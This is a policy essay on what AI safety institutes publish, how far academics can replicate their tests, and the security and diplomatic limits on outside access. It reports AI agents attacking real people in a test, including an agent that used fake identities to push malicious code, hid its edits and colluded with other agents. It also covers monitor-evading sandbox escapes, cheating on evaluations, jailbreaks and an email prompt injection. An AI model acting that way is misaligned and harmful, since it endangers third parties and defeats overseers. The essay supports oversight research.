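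## What the institutes publish and how far outsiders can use it

Most academics will never work with an institute's staff, so they benefit from its model access only through what it publishes. An institute may report how a named model did in its tests, or pool results from many models without naming any. Some findings appear only as a short passage in a document the developer publishes with its model. The institutes also release software and test sets. Researchers can use the software to check a specific claim in a report on a named model, but neither the report nor the software helps much if they can't get the version the institute tested.

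### Reports on named models

The broadest public reports on unreleased American models date from late 2024. The British and American institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, 13 days after its release. Both reports covered biology, hacking and software development, and compared the new model with older ones.

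No joint report of that breadth on an American model has followed, judging by the list of posts on UK AISI's blog up to late October 2026. After the o1 report, the blog has no post devoted to a named American model until November 2025. Such posts then became more common, but each usually covers one subject:

| Published | Model | Institute | Subject | Model's status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Both | Biology, hacking, software, safeguards | Closed, tested before release |
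| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Both | Biology, hacking, software | Closed, tested before release |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek models | US CAISI | Performance and security | Open weights |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | Alignment | Closed, Opus 4.5 tested before release |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 (separate posts) | UK AISI | Hacking | Closed |
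| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | US CAISI | General abilities, including hacking | Open weights |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | US CAISI | General abilities, hacking, safeguards | Open weights |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Both | Hacking | Weights due later that month |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Unauthorised attacks in simulations | Closed |
| October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | UK AISI | Behaviour in a test that went wrong | Closed |

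Since the o1 report, US CAISI has mostly published evaluations of Chinese models. Its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out the month after officials halted the centre's public model reviews, so the halt did not cover every Chinese model, at least at first.

UK AISI sometimes publishes detailed work on American models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a hacking test in which the model had attacked real people. In the simulation, Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. An academic could look for the same mismatch between what a model says and what it does in any public AI agent, without access to the version UK AISI used.

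### The American evaluations of Chinese models

US CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 in response to the AI Action Plan, according to NIST. It later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST described as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

These reports can add to what developers publish, as US CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro did. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. US CAISI ran nine benchmarks, some of which DeepSeek had not reported, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

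PortBench and the abstract reasoning test on which DeepSeek's model also did badly are private, so outsiders can't check those scores. They can check part of the finding with US CAISI's public set of 285 hacking challenges, which shows a gap of similar size, 32 per cent against 71, although the centre estimated DeepSeek's score from a sample of the challenges.

The eight-month figure depends on a method from educational testing called item response theory. The centre gives each model *i* an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks:

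P(model *i* solves task *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*i* − δ*j*))

It then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. To recalculate these abilities, an outsider would need to know which model solved which task. The centre publishes the formula and the average score on each benchmark, but not that record, which it could release without revealing any of the questions.

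### Open and closed models on hacking tasks

UK AISI staff also compared open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. They used 70 hacking tasks, ranging from those that suit a technically minded novice to those that need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at a task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

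GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the best open models four to seven months behind the closed ones. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months using internal tests, so outsiders can't check whether the gap has narrowed.

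A university could afford to repeat the longer test. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten runs with each of the four models would cost about $2,200. But it would also need the simulated network, which UK AISI's post describes but does not offer for download.

US CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different tests and also rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6. The agreement makes the four-month estimate more credible, although the two institutes work closely together and may share assumptions about what to measure.

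Private companies had tested GLM-5.2 within nine days of its release, three weeks before US CAISI published its evaluation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it level with leading American models on the companies' own benchmarks. US CAISI considered it significantly less capable than the strongest American models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and investigate the disagreement. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covered another evaluation that found the model lagged much further on safety than on ability.

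The institutes can also publish quickly. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later, before the weights were due. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. A university could repeat the ExploitBench test once it had the weights, but not the simulated network attack in The Last Ones.

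### The Frontier AI Trends Report

For its first two years, UK AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. On 18 December 2025 it published the Frontier AI Trends Report, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls its first public overview. The report covers tests of more than 30 models and is due to become a regular publication, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

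Models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9 per cent in late 2023 to 50 per cent. On 11 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent in summer 2025. UK AISI also found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not name the models or companies in these results, because the institute wanted to show general trends rather than rank products. It also withholds the details of high-risk tasks. This makes some of the most interesting results hard to use. For example, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Outside researchers can conclude that better protection is possible, but without the models' names they can't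 look for the safeguard that made the difference.

The institute sometimes tested models before release or with different safeguards from the public version, and its charts don't mark which models these were. For some models released before 2025, it tested a later version but plotted the score at the original release date, which can make early models look better than they were and progress look slower. Outsiders can't correct the trend without knowing which scores are affected.

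Hiding models' names isn't always necessary to protect anyone. The report's charts on persuasion label the models A, B and C, but the *Science* paper by UK AISI staff and academic colleagues names every model it used, so readers can look up the names there.

The institute also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were sandbagging. It found no case of a model reasoning openly about it, but acknowledges that its detector might have missed some. An academic with a better detector could learn a lot from the same records, but the records are not public. The institute's account of its detection methods is easier to use, because a university can try to improve those methods on open models. On small models, probes of internal activity kept working as tasks got harder, while monitors that read only a model's text became less accurate. On a larger model with a more complex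 task, both did worse.

### The December 2026 monitoring report

On 2 December 2026 UK AISI published a narrower study of its pre-release tests, this time naming some of the models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) studied how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something it shouldn't. The monitor is usually another model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. UK AISI summarised the result in the title *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

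One cause is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

The researchers also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16 per cent of all runs.

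An outsider would struggle to confirm this result, because UK AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The public version might refuse more often or trigger a filter. Another model, codenamed DERWENT, scored 32 per cent, but the institute did not disclose who made it, so outsiders cannot tell which model to test. The maths result is easier to follow up, since a researcher can give public models similar problems and tell them to answer without any working.

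### Passages in developers' system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's abilities, risks and testing. Some include a short passage on an institute's findings. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that UK AISI had found several jailbreaks, including one that got past every layer of protection. OpenAI said it was fixing that one. The card does not include the prompts or a success rate.

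A researcher can learn from such a passage that a weakness existed, but can't measure it or tell whether the repair worked. The developer also decides what goes into its card, so a reader can't know whether it left out other findings from the institute.

Developers usually publish system cards on the day of release, when people are deciding whether to use the model. The cards matter most in the United States, because US CAISI seldom publishes its own reports on American models, so a paragraph in a system card may be the only public record of a test. A developer could make that paragraph much more useful by stating how many attempts were made, which version of the model was tested and which safeguards were on. These details would not normally help an attacker much.

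### Inspect and the released test sets

UK AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in spring 2024. Ian Hogarth, then its chair, hoped that shared open-source tools would help companies, academics and governments coordinate their work. US CAISI now uses Inspect as well. An evaluation with it goes like this:

1. The researcher loads a set of tasks, each with a correct answer or another condition for success.
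2. They choose how the model will approach the tasks. It may answer a single prompt, hold a longer conversation, or work as an agent that can use tools and run commands in a sandbox.
3. They name a model. Inspect sends the tasks to a developer's API or to an open model on the researcher's own computers.
4. Inspect scores the results by comparing them with the correct answers, running a program that checks them, or asking another model to grade them.
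5. It saves a log of the prompts, answers, commands and scores, so the researcher can see how the model got each result.

A researcher can run the same test on a different model by changing the name in the third step. Two laboratories can also exchange code to find out whether a difference in scores comes from the model or the set-up.

UK AISI has added many tools since then. Inspect Evals, from November 2024, contains dozens of ready-made tests. ControlArena helps researchers study ways to keep an untrustworthy AI agent under control, and Inspect Scout helps them analyse logs. In March 2026 the institute introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the containers that many programmers use to isolate software. US CAISI's public sets include its hacking challenges and three collections totalling 143 competition maths problems.

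So a university can rerun much of this testing. To check GLM-5.2's score of 91.4 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, its researchers would download the model, rent suitable processors, load the questions into Inspect and copy the settings that US CAISI published. Before relying on its own set-up, the centre similarly reproduced the scores that Z.ai had reported on GPQA-Diamond and one maths test.

Researchers still need their own access to a model to test it with Inspect. For a closed model, that usually means the public version with its filters on. The institute may also withhold its test questions. Inspect Cyber, for instance, provides a framework for building hacking tests but doesn't include UK AISI's own suite of 96 tasks.

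### Trying to replicate one result

A university group might want to confirm one of US CAISI's better-documented findings, that GLM-5.2 is worse than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at turning software flaws into working attacks. The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw the model can earn up to 16 flags, for steps that range from crashing the program to taking full control of it. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent of the available flags, and Opus 4.8 earned 38.1 per cent.

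The group would have most of what it needs for GLM-5.2, but not for Opus 4.8:

| What the group needs | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Available: public weights, and US CAISI states which compressed version it ran | Name only, with no dated version |
| Prompts and agent | Partly: the benchmark is public, but US CAISI rewrote it for Inspect and did not include that code | Same |
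| Safeguards | Same as in the public model, with no outside filters added | Missing: US CAISI tested with the outside filters off |
| Logs | Missing | Missing |
| Scoring | Rules available, but not the results for each task or the number of runs | Same |

The safeguards are the biggest problem. The public version of Opus 4.8 has filters that may stop it halfway through an attack, while GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate test on ten of the tasks. The group could find that GLM-5.2 scores higher even if the American centre was right about the underlying abilities. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2 per cent, would be even harder to include because Anthropic did not release it to the public.

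Small differences in prompts can also change scores. On maths tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower when US CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The centre also gets lower scores than other testers on a well-known programming benchmark, which it thinks is probably due to its prompts, agent software and token limits.

Outsiders could use logs to check whether a model earned its score without cheating. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations and warned that its monitor might have missed some cases. The ExploitBench scores could also reflect cheating, or failures caused by a broken tool. Developers sometimes have better access to logs than other outsiders. Anthropic staff studied transcripts of AISI's own test runs for *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

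Even the institutes' own figures for GLM-5.2 differ. The report NIST released on 17 July gives a score of 21.4 per cent. The UK AISI and US CAISI page on Kimi K3, published six days later and updated in August, gives the model 24 per cent on the same benchmark and does not explain the change. The first score has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the second has the same, the difference of about 2.6 points is twice its standard error of about 1.3 (the square root of 0.9² + 0.9²). Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 20, so it might be luck, but the institutes may also have changed the settings. A university that got 19 per cent could not tell whether it had made a mistake unless it had the logs from both official runs and could compare the results flaw by flaw.

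## How security and testing duties limit openness

Releasing logs or admitting a university group to a test takes time from staff who also have to test the model. An institute may have only a few days with an unreleased model, and its staff and computing power are limited. The version it tests may also be more dangerous than the one the public will get. These difficulties would remain even if every developer dropped its confidentiality terms.

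### Short test periods

Visiting researchers can add little testing time to an exercise as short as UK AISI's week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an example with invented numbers, ten staff test a model for five working days, a total of 50 person-days. Two university researchers join them but spend the first two days setting up, so they contribute three days each, or six person-days. Two staff members also spend three days each helping them and checking their work, which leaves the total at 50.

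In a test of 20 working days, the same visitors would contribute 36 person-days and probably need only a little more help. A visitor with a rare skill could still be worth including in a short test. An institute could save time by vetting people before the model arrives.

Time pressure is a weaker reason to exclude researchers once a model has been released. An institute that still has the test version a month later could let a university use it without delaying anyone. The results would come too late to affect the release, but they could improve the next test.

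Testing may also start earlier in future. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) warns that risks now emerge while developers are still building their models. If institutes began testing at that stage, they might have months to test instead of days. But developers guard half-finished models closely, so they might let even fewer people take part. Sometimes an institute gets no time at all. UK AISI faced that risk in September 2026, when Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies might not let it test their new models.

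### Limited computing and staff

Hacking tests need a lot of computing power because an agent may try many approaches before one works. If testers stop the agent early, it looks less capable than it is. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute reported evidence, gathered with the security company Irregular, that evaluators need large token budgets to measure the hacking ability of recent models. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute added in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

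If a model can solve a difficult task in one attempt out of five, an institute with enough computing power for ten attempts has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. If the institute gives half of that computing power to a university for a different experiment, it can make only five attempts, and the chance falls to 67 per cent. It would then be three times as likely to conclude, wrongly, that the model can't do the task.

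More money wouldn't always solve a shortage of computing power. A closed model normally runs on its developer's servers, so before release an institute can probably use only as much computing power as the developer sets aside for it. UK AISI's priority access to public supercomputers helps only with open models.

Staff are also scarce, especially at US CAISI. The people best able to check that an academic's experiment is safe and to remove secrets from the results usually also run the tests.

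### RUSI's framework for outside access

The danger of leaks and misuse is harder to measure than staff time. The most detailed public attempt to map it is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published in May by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The paper draws on 39 experts, many of whom attended three online workshops between October and December 2025. The participants included developers, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported the project.

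The framework covers access to closed models by evaluation companies and independent researchers. It leaves out government testers, so it isn't a guide to how UK AISI or US CAISI should protect their own work. It's more useful for judging the people to whom an institute might pass access. It sorts the threats into seven categories:

- **Model theft:** copying the weights, or training an imitation on the model's answers.
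- **Capability reconstruction:** learning enough about how a developer built its model to make a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** changing the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor.
- **Safety bypass:** getting round the safeguards with a jailbreak or with hidden instructions.
- **Accidental exposure:** revealing sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** using a tester's stolen password or access key.
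- **Access persistence:** using access that should have ended with the test.

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, meaning the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible result of the others.

One of the paper's examples closely resembles academic access. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Most of the other examples didn't involve evaluators. In one, thieves stole access tokens for a customer-service chatbot and used them to take companies' data. The paper acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. It is therefore unclear from the public record whether evaluators rarely leak models or data, or whether such leaks happen but rarely become public.

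The paper's Access–Risk Matrix compares types of access with types of threat. These are some of its ratings, with a dash where it gives none:

| Type of access | Model theft | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | Medium | High | – |
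| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | High | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | Low | High | – |

A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without this kind of access, not that an incident is likely. The ratings are based on expert judgement, published research and reported incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

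The matrix supports handling academic requests according to the access they require. A researcher who wants to read activations needs access that could let someone steal the weights, unless the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. A researcher who wants to fine-tune the model could also remove its safeguards. Someone who asks only for test results poses less risk overall, but even results get a high rating for accidental exposure because they can reveal weaknesses that the developer hasn't repaired. Institutes therefore still need to check derived findings before sharing them, even though these are the easiest thing to share.

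In its summary of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, RUSI recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. The paper proposes matching precautions to the risk. These precautions include screening testers, logging their sessions, using systems that prevent them from exporting the model, and making their credentials expire automatically. The paper also suggests legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.

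This advice is sensible, but it would be harder to apply when an institute passes access on than when a developer gives it directly to an evaluator. The paper makes developers responsible for the technical precautions and shares most of the others between developers and evaluators. Adding an institute would mean deciding who screens the academic, who reads the session logs and who pays if something goes wrong.

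### Agents that attacked real people

In July 2026 UK AISI had a serious security failure that no outside researcher caused. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes a test in which AI agents tried to break into simulated computer networks. Staff were comparing a new network with an older one by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs.

They had deliberately given the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The staff counted 19 actions against real people or organisations, spread over ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

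In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used its accounts.

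The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert and cut off internal access to the most capable models. They found no evidence of real harm, but concluded that the agents had come close to succeeding in several cases.

The agents had internet access by design, so they hadn't broken out of their sandbox. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had told them what they were not allowed to do online. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible by the intended route. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed, so the error can't be the whole explanation. UK AISI's later study of Mythos 5 found the same tendency to attack in a simulation.

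UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October it announced that it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026):

1. It restricts internet access more tightly, and staff have to justify granting it.
2. It monitors tests as they run, so that it can flag or block an action outside the task.
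3. It designs tests on the assumption that a capable agent may go beyond its instructions, and checks that the agent can solve the task in the intended way.

The second change addresses a criticism that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made in August. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports his argument that organisations can't rely on detecting a problem after it has happened.

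Incidents like this can also interrupt testing elsewhere. The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for about a month after Claude models broke into live systems, and had resumed them with stricter safeguards. A doctoral student whose thesis depended on such access would have lost that month.

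### What the precautions would cost a university

*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from 12 November 2026, gives an idea of what a university laboratory would need. It covers tests in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with reduced safeguards. It advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent might misuse its tools, give it as few permissions as possible, use credentials that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns them not to rely only on prompts or a model's own safeguards to control the risk.

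Much of this is ordinary security practice that a good computer science department could do. Constant supervision is harder, because an agent can work all night and someone has to be able to stop it at any hour. A five-day test lasts 120 hours, or 15 eight-hour shifts, which is a full working week for three people.

Suppose a laboratory hires three people for this at £80,000 each, including pensions and overheads. It would spend £240,000 a year on them, more than the largest grant from UK AISI's Challenge Fund, before paying any researchers. If it tested two models a year, the three would be on shift for only two weeks of the year. Researchers could take some of the shifts, and an automatic shutdown would reduce the need for people to watch, but the laboratory would still have to build and test that system.

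The work also takes time. UK AISI needed about two months to finish what it calls the first phase, even with several teams and the NCSC's support. A university department with fewer resources would probably take longer, and the model it wanted to test might have been replaced by then.

These burdens don't apply to every kind of research. Someone who studies how an unreleased chatbot answers medical questions, with its filters on and no access to tools, needs a secure connection and a promise of confidentiality, but not a team working night shifts. The same is largely true of a researcher who reads activations on a developer's server. The danger of hacking tests is not a good reason for an institute to refuse either of them access.

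### Fifty more people with access

Every additional person is another chance for a leak, even if each is trustworthy. As an illustration, assume that each person with access has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a leak in a given year. No one has measured the real figure. For *n* people with an individual chance *p*, the chance of at least one leak is:

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of 50 people independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9 per cent. If 100 staff with the same individual risk already had access, adding the 50 would raise the annual chance of a leak from 9.5 to 13.9 per cent.

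Vetting and hosted access would both reduce the added risk. Hosted access means that researchers work on a system the developer or institute controls and never receive the weights. The reductions here are assumptions too:

| Precaution | Yearly chance per person | Chance of at least one leak among 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Vetting that halves the risk | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| Hosted access that removes four-fifths of the risk | 0.02% | 1.0% |
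| Both | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Hosted access would also make most leaks less serious. A careless researcher could reveal some of the model's answers or a jailbreak, but couldn't leak the model itself, as someone did by putting LLaMA on BitTorrent.

The formula assumes that one person's leak doesn't make another's more or less likely, which is doubtful for 50 people who share a system. If an attacker also has a 2 per cent chance each year of breaking into a shared university server, the chance of at least one leak rises from 4.9 to 6.8 per cent. If instead most of each person's 0.1 per cent risk came from the same shared weakness, the chance of at least one leak would be lower than 4.9 per cent, but a single break-in could expose everyone's work. For a shared system, securing the server may matter more than reducing the number of researchers.

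### What outsiders can find

The calculation covers only the risk of a leak, but a government weighing that risk also has to estimate the benefit of admitting outside researchers. Suppose each of the 50 has a 2 per cent chance in a year of discovering a serious flaw that the official testers missed. If we again assume independence, the chance that at least one of them does so is 64 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, because researchers tend to look in similar places.

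In October 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute argued that the science of evaluation benefits when more groups attempt rigorous tests and approach the risks from different angles.

There is good evidence that outsiders find real faults. In early 2025 researchers at Aim Security Labs discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would leak private data from the recipient's organisation when it processed the message. Hurel and colleagues cite the case as an example of a safety bypass, but it also shows that independent researchers found a weakness in a major company's product. The public competition that UK AISI sponsored in 2025 is further evidence, since participants got every model in it to break its rules.

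Aim Security Labs found EchoLeak in a released product, though, and most of the competition's models were also public. These cases support letting many people examine a model. They are weaker evidence that academics need access before release, when the official testers may find the worst problems anyway. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, so its testers are already capable.

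The July incident is more direct evidence that the team has blind spots. People outside the institute stopped the malicious code. A maintainer rejected it, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI also admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. A visiting researcher might have asked why the agents needed that access.

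However, an experienced visitor could easily have shared the assumption, because UK AISI describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in such tests. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reported doubts about the science and independence of outside evaluators, even as Anthropic and OpenAI gave them more work. An academic who specialises in network security and doesn't earn a living from testing AI models might have been more likely to object.

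After the incident, UK AISI announced that it intended to work with METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, on an independent review. The two were still settling the review's scope in August. A reviewer would probably need to see the agents' logs, which contain attacks on real people by a model with its filters off. If UK AISI can give METR safe access to the logs, it could use much the same arrangement for a university studying them.

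## Would opening the institutes to academics cost them developers' cooperation?

Even if a university met every security condition, an institute might still turn it away for fear of losing the developer's cooperation. The argument for doing so goes like this:

1. Developers let the institutes test unreleased models voluntarily, so they can stop.
2. Developers badly want to keep those models secret.
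3. Each extra person with access makes a leak, or embarrassing criticism, more likely.
4. If academics came with the institutes, developers would therefore share less.

Several people have defended parts of this argument. According to TIME, British officials believed in 2023 that staying on good terms with the companies mattered far more than pressing them and risking access. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the institute wanted to "preserve our relationships with labs" and that he thought this was hard to avoid while access was purely voluntary. Developers themselves made the point about secrecy when they refused to hand over their models' weights. Hurel and colleagues mapped how wider access can lead to leaks, though they didn't want security concerns to block important tests. None of these people applied the argument to academics who work through an institute.

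### The early disputes

In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let his government test their models before release. He announced the deal that June as "early or priority access", but according to TIME nobody had settled what the phrase meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused because they feared many other governments would then ask for them too. Relations became strained. The officials then realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

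Access came slowly after that. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let the institute test a model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. The institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, but TIME could confirm early access to only three frontier models: Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

These disputes were about model weights and whether the companies could watch the tests, and academics had no part in them. The government demanded the weights, the developers' most valuable property, which is a far bigger request than letting in a few professors. The companies refused, the government backed down, and testing eventually went ahead. An institute that asked a developer to admit two academics would probably risk a refusal, not the end of the relationship. But the strain may have contributed to the slow start,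 and an institute with a model due next week has no time for a long negotiation.

### September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), anyone could use Fable, while only vetted people and organisations could use Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology and hacking. UK AISI did not get the model in advance. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing a frontier model before launch. UK AISI could have used Fable from launch day, but Fable's filters would have interfered with a hacking test.

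Anthropic did not explain its decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. The company said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations had access to the model, and that it was working with the US government to admit more partners at home and abroad (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

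On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. A senior official also gave the reason "because they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

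That last claim is hard to check. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. This fits the policy if American testers had already finished testing it, but it's unclear whether they had.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times reported that developers could again give UK AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes, and mentioned no conditions. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the decision a big win for Britain.

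### When access resumed, and on what terms

UK AISI had access to Anthropic's unreleased models again by early November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and the system card for those models has a section on UK AISI's testing, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The date testing began isn't public. If the American request stayed in force until about the day of the Telegraph's report, UK AISI had at most four weeks of access before release, though Anthropic may have received permission earlier.

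The terms aren't public either, but UK AISI's December study of monitoring provides some evidence about them. The institute tested a pre-release version of the model with the safeguards switched off, then named the model and published an unflattering result less than a month after release. So there's no sign that Anthropic or the White House demanded greater secrecy in return for renewed access. They could still have agreed on a condition that wouldn't show in the published results, such as letting American testers go first.

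It is also unclear whether UK AISI ever got special versions of Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. All three were public by the time Politico reported the request, so the institute could use them as a customer, but it could no longer warn the developers of a problem before launch.

### What caused the break

UK AISI lost model access in late September, reportedly at the request of the US government. Nobody involved is reported to have mentioned academics, and the institute's published grant programmes don't promise academics any access to unreleased models. This shows how easily the institute can lose access, but it doesn't confirm that involving outside researchers would make developers less willing to share.

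The cause is less certain for Mythos 5.1. The US government is the most likely explanation, because Anthropic's announcement mentioned it and the official described a policy for every new frontier model, but two other explanations are possible.

Security problems that summer could have contributed. When Mythos 5.1 came out, UK AISI's pause in its riskiest hacking tests still had a month left, and Anthropic had only just ended its own. This could explain why the institute did no hacking tests on the model, but not why it got no access at all, since it could have tested the model's knowledge of biology or its willingness to deceive. Anthropic did let METR test the model.

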